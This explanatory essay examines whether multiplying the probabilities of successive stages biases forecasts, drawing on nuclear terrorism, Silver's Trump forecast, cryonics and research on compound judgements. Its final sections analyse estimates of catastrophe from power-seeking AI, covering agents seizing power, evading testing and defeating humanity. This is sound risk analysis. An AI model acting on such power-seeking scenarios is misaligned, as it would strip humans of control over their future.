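Mueller's chapter for the Cato Institute reviews the obstacles again but does not multiply probabilities. He concludes that a terrorist bomb looks "extremely unlikely", even if a group wanted one and tried hard to get it. He also accepts that cost-effective measures to reduce the probability further may be justified because the damage would be so great. He and Bunn both allow for some spending on prevention, though Mueller could justify much of it only if the probability were far above one in 3.5 billion.

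## Is it a fallacy to forecast by multiplying stages?

Events have done little to settle whether Mueller or Bunn is right, but the same method has also been used on a question that was resolved within a year. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, used it to estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Trump won the nomination, and the forecast became the standard example for people who call the method a fallacy.

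### Trump's six stages

The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump would have to pass: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage, and (1/2)^6 is 1/64, or 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2 percent.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, blamed the gap on what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the mistake of listing many stages and multiplying probabilities that don't properly account for the earlier stages having been passed,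 which makes the final estimate too low.

The gap does not prove that 2 percent was too low in August 2015, and Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable then. A forecaster could have given each of the first four stages 38 percent and the last two together 75 percent, and still reached 1.6 percent. The mistake seems to be giving a candidate who had survived four stages only even odds at the fifth. Keeping the first four stages at 50 percent each and giving the last two together 75 percent raises the original forecast to 4.7 percent.

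Silver published a post-mortem in May 2016. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports Silver's explanation that his team got the 2 percent by turning subjective odds into percentages rather than from a statistical model, because the present nomination system dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. In early January 2016, Silver gave Trump a 12 or 13 percent chance. If Trump had passed two stages by then, even odds at the other four would have meant 6 percent, so Silver had raised his estimate by more than his own stages required. But Business Insider reported that he had added a note in December about the hardest hurdles between Trump and the nomination. Later stages that are harder can cancel out the evidence from earlier successes.

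According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver thought in the post-mortem that his early forecasts had been overconfident, but he pointed out that it is hard to judge a probability from one event. Something with a 2 percent chance should still happen one time in fifty. However, the result does favour a forecaster who had said 12 percent over one who had said 2 percent, by six to one.

Silver also argued that he should have started Trump's chances at 10 to 12 percent. He compared Trump with six or eight earlier candidates, all of whom had lost. If every success rate from zero to one is equally likely beforehand, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5 percent for six failures and 10 percent for eight. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, objected in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the choice of starting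 point is a matter of taste, and doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost.

Wang had relied on polls, which he thought had long pointed to Trump. In another post, *Did data journalism lose*, he said that Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable by early February and that using the six stages had committed FiveThirtyEight to a wrong path. If he is right, Silver's main mistake was to neglect direct evidence about the outcome. Both better conditional probabilities and less attention to the stages would have helped.

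### Three errors

Yudkowsky describes three errors, which can occur separately. The first is failing to condition on earlier success. Silver certainly knew that the probabilities should be conditional, but Yudkowsky suspects that he pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of one who had already won several states. People also seem to change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. The earlier example of a few highly capable groups among many ordinary ones shows how large this error can become over twenty steps.

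Each stage Trump passed was also evidence that forecasters who trusted the polls understood the race better than Silver did. To condition fully on four successes, Silver would have had to imagine being persuaded by people he disagreed with, which is harder than adjusting a probability.

The second error is to avoid probabilities near one. If an event has a 90 percent chance and an analyst splits it into twenty steps, the steps must average about 99.5 percent each. Few people are comfortable assigning a probability that high twenty times. The table shows the highest total probability an analyst can reach when no step is allowed to exceed a given limit.

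| Highest probability used at any step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 26 percent | 11 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 74 percent | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 94 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |

Arbital suggests that the market's 75 percent in March meant something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance at the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up, especially to readers who knew the research on overconfidence. A sceptic who wants a low answer can exploit this suspicion of high figures by adding stages.

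An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, supports the idea that people's probability estimates drift toward 50 percent. One group gave high or low limits for 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking, setting each limit so that they judged the odds to be nine to one that the true value lay below a high limit or above a low one. A second group saw the typical limits and stated their own odds. Their median answer was three to one, or 75 percent instead of 90. Compared with the true values, the first group was overconfident and the second underconfident. An analyst who likewise gave 75 percent instead of 90 at each of twenty steps would get a product of 0.3 percent instead of 12 percent.

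The third error is to overlook other routes to the outcome, so that an optional stage becomes a required one. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed the sixth. Suppose that he had a 50 percent chance of winning outright and, if he did not, a 50 percent chance of winning at the convention. His chance after four stages was then

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

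This happens to equal the market's figure, although both numbers are still Silver's even odds. Yudkowsky did not think this error was critical in Silver's case, but said he had often seen it elsewhere.

He concluded that the whole approach was "a doomed methodology" and that nobody should use it. That claim is much stronger than the three errors support, since an analyst can correct all of them and still multiply the probabilities.

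### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional. Each was the chance that something would go wrong if nothing earlier on his list had. For example, he estimated the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business if society had not collapsed. He had also tried to imagine the world at each stage. If people could scan a frozen brain and run it on a computer, computers would probably be powerful and cheap, so he gave a low probability to the cost being too high. He agreed that it is very hard to fully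 take into account a string of imagined successes, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

He thought only one of the alternative routes mattered. Reviving the body was another possibility, but he gave it less than a 0.1 percent chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. Adding such a small probability to the total would barely change it.

Kaufman accepted part of the criticism about middling probabilities. His first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they together gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He had corrected this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still regarded the list as a trick. Kaufman denied that he had added stages to get a low answer. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability of success would make him sign up.

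Defenders of step models reply that only misuse of the chain rule is an error, so the multiplication itself should not be called a fallacy. Yudkowsky's best answer is that if people consistently misjudge the conditional probabilities in the same direction, a valid formula will still give them bad forecasts.

Whether multiplying stages is a fallacy depends on the method's track record, and Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples. One was a failed forecast chosen after the event, and the outcome of the other is not yet known. Kaufman's counterexample is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will complete a series of steps. If 20 percent of a website's visitors look at a product, 10 percent of those put it in a basket, and half of those pay, then one visitor in a hundred buys something. Kaufman says that such estimates do pretty well, and much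 better than guessing the final rate directly.

But a funnel avoids the main difficulty because the business can observe the conditional rates. It measures each rate among people who have completed the earlier steps, and it can check the rates against thousands of visitors. For nuclear terrorism, nobody has observed any group reach most of the later steps. The funnel shows that the method works with good conditional data, which few of the critics would dispute, but it doesn't show that the method works with guesses.

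### The mirror error

The same habits can also make an event look almost certain. If people avoid probabilities near zero as well as near one, an analyst can create this impression by listing many alternative routes to it, giving each a modest-sounding chance and combining them.

Suppose that a country has twenty sites with bomb material, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of losing some to thieves in the next ten years. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

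1 − 0.995^20 = 0.095,

or just under 10 percent. An analyst who thinks 0.5 percent sounds overconfident might write 5 percent instead, and the total becomes 64 percent. With sixty such sites it would be 95 percent.

Wrongly assuming independence makes the error larger. If only one gang in the country could rob any of the sites, and it may never try, most of the sites are safe or in danger together. Treating the sites as twenty independent chances exaggerates the risk, just as treating five secrecy barriers as independent exaggerates the difficulty of a plot.

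People seldom write this calculation out. More often, they say that something could happen in many ways and let the listener conclude that it is likely, which leaves no numbers to criticise. Bunn's model avoids part of this problem because listing more routes does not add attempts. For example, splitting the black market into two markets with the same success rate would not change his result.

### How people judge chains of events

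If people multiplied badly in only one direction, the case against step models would be simpler. But people who judge a whole chain at once tend to rate it too likely. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets, some on a single event and others on several events combined. Tversky and Kahneman describe three bets of this kind:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
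|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red | 50 percent |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time | 48 percent |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red, replacing the marble each time | 52 percent |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries. Both times they chose the slightly worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. People who start from the 90 percent chance of red on each draw overestimate the chance of seven in a row, and people who start from a 10 percent chance underestimate the chance of getting at least one red in seven tries.

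They concluded that people will overestimate the chance of success for a project in which every stage has to work, and underestimate the risk of failure for a complex system that fails if any one part fails. Every stage of a terrorist plot has to work, so people who consider the plot as a whole should tend to overestimate its chance of success. The experiments therefore support Mueller's complaint about the alarmists.

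Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance that two events will both happen. Twenty-nine students at the University of Basel learned how common solid-coloured marbles were in five boxes by watching repeated samples. They then estimated the chance of getting a particular marble from each of two boxes. Their estimates were too high by an average of 18 percentage points. After seeing more samples, they ranked the combinations more accurately, but their estimates were still too high by an average of 17 points.

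Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, when they should have multiplied them. For example, with a weight of 80 percent on the lower probability and 20 percent on the higher, chances of 50 and 80 percent average to 56 percent, while the correct product is 40 percent. In a second experiment, participants overestimated less when memory aids kept the separate probabilities in front of them. This is the most direct support here for splitting a question, because writing the numbers down made it easier to multiply them, as a step model requires.

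In those experiments the draws were independent and the proportions fixed, which is often not true of real chains. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a blog post prompted by Yudkowsky's argument, describes a burglar with a 90 percent chance of picking each of ten locks. If the locks are independent, the chance of opening all ten is about 35 percent, but people tend to guess much higher. The post suggests that they may be sensibly allowing for skill, because someone who has opened nine locks is obviously good at picking them.

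This does not justify the marble bets, because earlier draws give no information about later ones when the contents of the bag are known. It may explain why the habit persists, since it would often be right outside the laboratory. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. The average error measured with marbles is therefore a poor guide to how far people misjudge the risk of a bomb plot.

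The two findings apply to different tasks. People who judge a long chain as a whole start near the probability of a typical link and give too high an estimate, while people who judge each link separately may pull each probability toward the middle, which makes the product too low. Bunn's 40 percent for building a bomb is a single judgement about a long chain, so it could be too high for the first reason. Mueller's even odds at each of twenty barriers, which he considered generous, look more like the second error.

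### What a list leaves out

A list of stages also changes what people notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams that work backward from a failure to its possible causes. Their trees showed why a car might not start. They had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and one branch for "all other problems". In one comparison, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three main branches missing.

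People should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems". But they were quite insensitive to what was left out, and mostly raised their estimates for the branches they could see. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Kaufman's several entries for "other" may have had a similar effect on his estimate.

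Later work confirmed that people do not move enough probability to the remaining category. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons: the missing causes are hard to bring to mind, the categories are ambiguous, and people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully allow for the omissions.

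In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, a general account of such results. The theory holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely. "Death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "accidental death", but people tend to give the longer version a higher probability. In a related study, doctors who read short descriptions of patients discounted diagnoses that the question did not name. The effect is weaker when people estimate how many cases out of a hundred fit each description than when they give a probability.

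Support theory predicts errors on both sides of the nuclear dispute. Mueller's list of twenty ways for a plot to fail should make failure seem more likely, while a list of opportunities for terrorists, such as unguarded reactors, corrupt officers and friendly governments, should make success seem more likely. Readers of either list will probably give too little weight to whatever it omits. The experiments cannot show which list produces the better estimate for nuclear terrorism because, unlike with a bag of marbles, the correct answer is unknown.

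### When splitting helps

Splitting a question is most useful when the errors in the parts are unrelated. Suppose an analyst's estimate for each step is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, as often too high as too low. Some of the errors cancel, so the product of three steps is typically wrong by a factor of about 2, and the product of twenty by a factor of about 6. That may be much better than a direct guess about an event nobody has seen.

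If every estimate is instead too low by a factor of 1.5, the errors don't cancel. The product of three estimates is too low by a factor of 3.4, and the product of twenty by a factor of more than 3,000. The number of steps matters so much in Yudkowsky's examples because the errors he describes are all in the same direction.

The following procedure is meant to catch errors of that kind before they multiply.

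1. Define the start of an attempt and the outcome. Before estimating anything, write down the total that would change the decision, as Kaufman did.
2. List the routes to the outcome. On each route, keep a step only if nobody can succeed without it, and merge steps that mostly depend on the same thing.
3. Before giving a step a number, describe who would have reached it and how they probably managed it.
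4. Multiply, and restate the result as a count, such as how many groups out of a hundred would get through.
5. Estimate the same stretch of the path as a single step. If the two answers differ, find out why and revise one or both.
6. Estimate the whole outcome by some method that doesn't use steps, and leave some weight for the possibility that the list is wrong.

In the nuclear case, ten of Mueller's barriers fall between the theft and a finished device, a part of the plot to which Bunn gives a single probability of 40 percent. If an analyst assigns an invented 80 percent to each of the ten barriers, the product is 11 percent, well below Bunn's figure. But five of the barriers concern keeping the project secret. Merging those five into one step at 80 percent leaves six steps and raises the product to 26 percent.

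The analyst then considers which groups would get this far. A group that has bribed insiders and stolen a large quantity of HEU probably has money and reliable people, so smuggling the material out and recruiting a team might each have a 90 percent chance of success. Multiplying the stages now gives a group with enough stolen material a 33 percent chance of finishing a working device, which is close to Bunn's estimate.

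Someone persuaded by the Swiss physicists whom Mueller cites would think 33 successes in a hundred far too many. They could accept every other number but give the two technical steps, design and manufacture, a combined chance of 10 percent instead of 64, so that only about five groups in a hundred would succeed. With Bunn's figures for acquisition, delivery and the rate of attempts, the ten-year risk is 25 percent if the technical chance is 64 percent, and 4 percent if it is 10 percent. The remaining disagreement is about whether a small team could design and make the device, and evidence from weapons scientists is relevant to that.

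The last check is weak here. Bunn counted three to six known acquisition attempts, all of which failed. Silver's formula for earlier candidates, 1/(n + 2), would give the next attempt a 12.5 to 20 percent chance of success, two to four times Bunn's figure. But that estimate comes almost entirely from assuming that every success rate was equally likely to begin with. Wang's objection to Silver applies more strongly to such a short record, and an analyst who began by expecting most attempts to fail would get a much lower number from the same failures.

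## How has the same dispute run over AI catastrophe?

Some researchers fear that people will build AI systems they cannot control, and that these systems will permanently take power from humanity. There are no past cases to count, so several writers have estimated the risk with step models. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in this debate, and he and his allies often accuse those who reach low estimates of committing the multiple-stage fallacy.

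### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the argument concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His estimate covers only catastrophes caused by what the table calls advanced agents, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by acquiring power.

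| Premise, given that the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents. | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40 percent | 21 percent |
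| 4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. He gave the second premise only 80 percent because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work, leaving little need for agents. On the third, he expected controlling a system's goals to be hard, but thought ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. He lowered his estimate for the fourth because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people time to react. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he stressed that damage on that scale falls far short of humanity losing control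 of its future.

Carlsmith warned about the same three errors that Yudkowsky describes. He treated the product as a lower bound because the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises were false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. But he also warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

When he assigned low and high probabilities to the six premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His own best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also somewhat distrusted the overall argument, because it seemed "a very specific way things could go" and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

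As a check, Carlsmith condensed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.6 percent, close to the result from the original six. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he had tried to make the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay discussed below, found no published change to the probabilities of the individual premises. Many different changes could account for the increase. For example, raising the fifth premise alone from 40 to 78 percent would bring the product to 10 percent.

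The 2021 probabilities are out of date in at least one respect. AI companies now sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so there is little doubt about the incentive to build agents. People can still argue about whether today's systems meet every part of the definition in the first premise, but that premise looks more likely than it did in 2021. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives an overall probability of 9.9 percent.

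The probabilities of the other premises should change too. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40 percent partly because fifty years is a long time to learn how to control such systems. If advanced agents arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, and 40 percent may be too low. But researchers can now study real agents, which may have made the problem easier. Updating only the premise that came true repeats the mistake of giving Trump even odds at the fifth stage after he had passed four.

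### Soares's objections

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report's reasoning but thought its estimate of 5 percent was much too low. His own figures for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version, he chose numbers off the cuff and got 69 percent.

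| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents feasible | 65 percent | 85 percent | 1.3 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 percent | 100 percent | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe agents much harder | 40 percent | 90 percent | 2.25 |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65 percent | 95 percent | 1.5 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40 percent | 95 percent | 2.4 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 100 percent | 1.05 |
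| All six | 5.1 percent | 69 percent | 13 |

Mueller and Bunn's estimates differed mainly because Mueller used twenty steps and Bunn used three. The two estimates of AI risk use the same six premises, so the number of steps cannot explain why they differ by a factor of 13. The third and fifth premises together account for a factor of more than 5, and on those the two men disagree about the world rather than the method.

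On the fifth premise, Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. AI might pass through that narrow range so quickly that the world never gets a serious but survivable warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and he doubts it will lead governments to ban even the riskiest virus research.

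In replies printed within the comments, Carlsmith accepts part of this. He was already considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because the worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the same ones where humanity loses power. But he points out that the public reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agrees that such an event might change minds, but thinks it very unlikely that a system could cause that much harm without being able to cause more.

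Soares also objects to the method, arguing that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near one in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

Carlsmith's numbers do not follow that pattern closely. If the habit had produced them, his three-premise result would be about eight times his six-premise result, but it is slightly lower. The number of premises therefore did not determine his answer as it did Mueller's. The closeness of the two results does not show that either is right, because he had made the two versions consistent. Soares's result fell from 77 to 69 percent when he moved from three premises to six, and he attributes some of that drop to the same habit in himself.

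### Correlated premises

Soares also thinks the premises are correlated, because a hidden common factor probably drives them. An invented example shows how much this could matter here.

Suppose that the first two premises are true and that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careful world, the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 20, 40 and 10 percent. In a careless one, they have 60, 90 and 70 percent. The averages are 40, 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's, and multiplying them gives 10 percent. But the chance that all three are true is

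0.5 × (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.193.

With Carlsmith's figures for the other three premises, the total risk rises from 5.1 to 9.5 percent. Even a strong common factor therefore less than doubles the estimate, whereas a similar mixture of groups multiplied a product of twenty steps by more than 20 million. If Carlsmith's figures already allowed for the correlation, as conditional probabilities should, the correction would also count it twice.

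Carlsmith replies that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", because some outcomes do require several separate things to happen. Multiplying probabilities is appropriate for a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A good list of premises shows how many separate things an outcome requires, without adding more. If one factor drives several premises, he would make it a premise itself. Silver, for example, could have asked directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

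He named some candidates for such a factor in the AI case, including very fast progress and governments' general inability to cope. But he thought the difficulty of controlling AI has little to do with when AI arrives or how well the world responds. The main link he saw was in the evidence, because if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about several of these questions, people should trust him more on the rest.

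That leaves out a link between timing and preparation. In a summary of his answers, Soares says he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. A later arrival would let people solve more of the technical problem first, though it would not make the problem itself any easier.

### Many routes, or one?

Soares's other objection is that catastrophe can happen in many ways. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, uses him and Carlsmith to illustrate two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe happens only if every condition on a list is met, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough.

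Carlsmith had allowed for some other routes, such as a developer building dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise. In his replies to Soares, he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, his total would be about 10 percent instead of 5.

Soares then reversed the list, suggesting that to survive until 2070, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that handles it competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares does not endorse these numbers. He uses them to show that each side can make the other's outcome look unlikely by listing several conditions that must all hold for it to happen.

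Carlsmith found this helpful but answered that survival does not strictly need all three. If humanity had a 40 percent chance of surviving when at least one was missing, the total chance of survival would be

0.225 + (0.775 × 0.4) = 0.535,

or more than twice the product. This is the same correction that critics ask of Carlsmith's list, applied to Soares's.

Carlsmith also wrote his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Soares rightly says that this does not test the method, because it is the same calculation subtracted from one. A real test would estimate the chance of survival from a separate list of what survival requires, then check whether that estimate and the original estimate of catastrophe add up to 100 percent.

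Such a list would also have to cover a longer period, because even if no catastrophe happens by 2070, people could still build a dangerous system in 2071.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer list of steps than Carlsmith's on a question close to his first premise. Their essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They gave each of ten steps a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

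| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60 percent |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40 percent |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16 percent |
| Cheap, good robots become widely available | 60 percent |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46 percent |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70 percent |
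| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90 percent |
| Wars do not derail it | 70 percent |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90 percent |
| Severe economic depressions do not derail it | 95 percent |

The product is 0.4 percent. To reach 10 percent with ten steps, the average step would need a probability of about 79 percent, which they thought unreasonably high.

Some of these steps may overlap. If chip production has expanded massively by 2043, a war has probably not wrecked the chip industry, so the chance of avoiding a derailing war should then be higher than 70 percent. Correcting this would not change the answer much, because the product would be only 1.1 percent even if all five kinds of derailment were impossible.

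The first three steps matter far more. Their probabilities multiply to 3.8 percent, and someone who thought all three were certain would get 10 percent from the other seven. The most important number is the 16 percent for running costs. An analyst can compare it with the price of AI services and its trend, so a disagreement about it is easier to settle than one about whether ten steps are too many.

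Their estimate is also low because their definition of transformative AI sets a high bar. A world full of cheap AI office workers but without good robots would not meet it, yet might easily contain Carlsmith's advanced agents. Their 0.4 percent is therefore the probability of something more demanding than his first premise, even apart from the earlier deadline.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

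In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord criticised the use of a single number for each factor in the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations are in the galaxy. In one of their examples, a civilisation has to pass nine hurdles to appear around a star. The chance of passing each hurdle could be anything from zero to 20 percent, with an average of 10. Multiplying the nine averages together, and then by 100 billion stars, gives 100 civilisations. But when a computer draws each chance at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100 because a minority of draws produce a great many civilisations.

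Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied this idea to AI in 2022. He surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. His questions had no 2070 deadline, assumed that human-level AI had been invented, and excluded cases where people deliberately told it to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but his headline figure was 1.6 percent, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

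A smaller example shows how the two kinds of figure can differ so much. Suppose catastrophe requires four independent steps, and the analyst considers each step equally likely to have a probability of 90 or 10 percent.

| Steps with a 90 percent probability | Chance of being in such a world | Risk of catastrophe in it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 66 percent |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3 percent |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.8 percent |
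| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09 percent |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01 percent |

The mean risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent, and about two-thirds of it comes from the worst of the sixteen cases. The median is 0.8 percent. The risk is no higher than that in eleven of the cases, because a product is low if any of its factors is low.

Both figures are correct, but only the mean, 6.25 percent, is the probability of catastrophe, because it weights each possible world by its likelihood. A government comparing the cost of prevention with the expected damage should use the mean. The median shows only that the analyst is probably in a world where the risk is low, and does not reflect how high the risk is in the other worlds.

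Bates's 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds rather than either of these. In the four-step example, that mean would be 0.9 percent. In the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what would justify using it to average over possible worlds. Another defended it as a good default for combining the forecasts of equally informed people, but noted that there were exceptions and that Ord had objected. Like the geometric mean of Mueller's and Bunn's estimates, the geometric mean of odds does not give the probability of the event.

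It also gives great weight to extreme answers. Bates had to change answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 because the method would not work otherwise. As he admits, this made a respondent who wrote 99.9 percent count as more certain than one who wrote 100.

His conclusion that most worlds are safe depends on the steps being largely unrelated. If the probabilities of the four steps in the example were always high together or low together, half of the worlds would have a 66 percent risk and the other half almost none. The mean risk would rise from 6.25 to 33 percent, and only half of the worlds would be safe.

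Differences between the respondents may hide a similar effect. If one person gives 90 percent at each of six steps and another gives 30 percent, their average answer is 60 percent, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7 percent. But the first person's own product is 53 percent and the second's is 0.07 percent, which average to 27 percent. In Bates's survey, direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2 percent, while multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent. For the experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Correlated opinions, routes missing from the list and a reluctance to give high probabilities could each explain these gaps.

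Bates's advice is sounder than his headline figure. He wants more research on which kind of world we are in, and thinks the best early clue is whether AI proves easy to control. In the four-step example, learning that one step has a 10 percent probability lowers the mean risk from 6.25 to 1.25 percent, while learning that the probability is 90 percent raises the mean risk to 11.25 percent. He also says that 1.6 percent is still high enough to justify spending on prevention.

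### The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an AI much more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Several critics replied by dividing the argument into stages. Kraus (2025) made the number of stages part of the objection by titling a review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. An unsettled question can still have a likely answer, so the title doesn't imply the 12.5 percent that a reader would get by giving each question even odds and multiplying.

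Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put numbers on five stages. As Harms, a researcher at MIRI, reports in a long rebuttal, Adelstein gave these chances that something would prevent disaster at each stage, provided nothing had done so earlier:

- people never build such an AI (10 percent);
- ordinary training makes it safe (70 percent);
- better methods make it safe (70 percent);
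- a near-disaster persuades people to shut it down (60 percent);
- it is unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

The risk is therefore

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by making each probability conditional on the earlier stages having failed. He still called a 2.6 percent risk of catastrophe insane. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes right and that Adelstein avoided the most obvious mistakes, but accuses him of all three errors Yudkowsky describes.

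The two figures of 70 percent are the easiest to test. If ordinary training has failed to make an AI safe, the problem is probably hard, which should also lower the chance that better methods will work. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the problem is easy, in which case any method has a 95 percent chance of working, and a 40 percent chance that it is hard, in which case any method has a 32.5 percent chance. Ordinary training then works 70 percent of the time, as Adelstein thinks. But if it fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 40 to 90 percent, and the next method has only a 39 percent chance of working. Adelstein's total would double to 5.3 percent.

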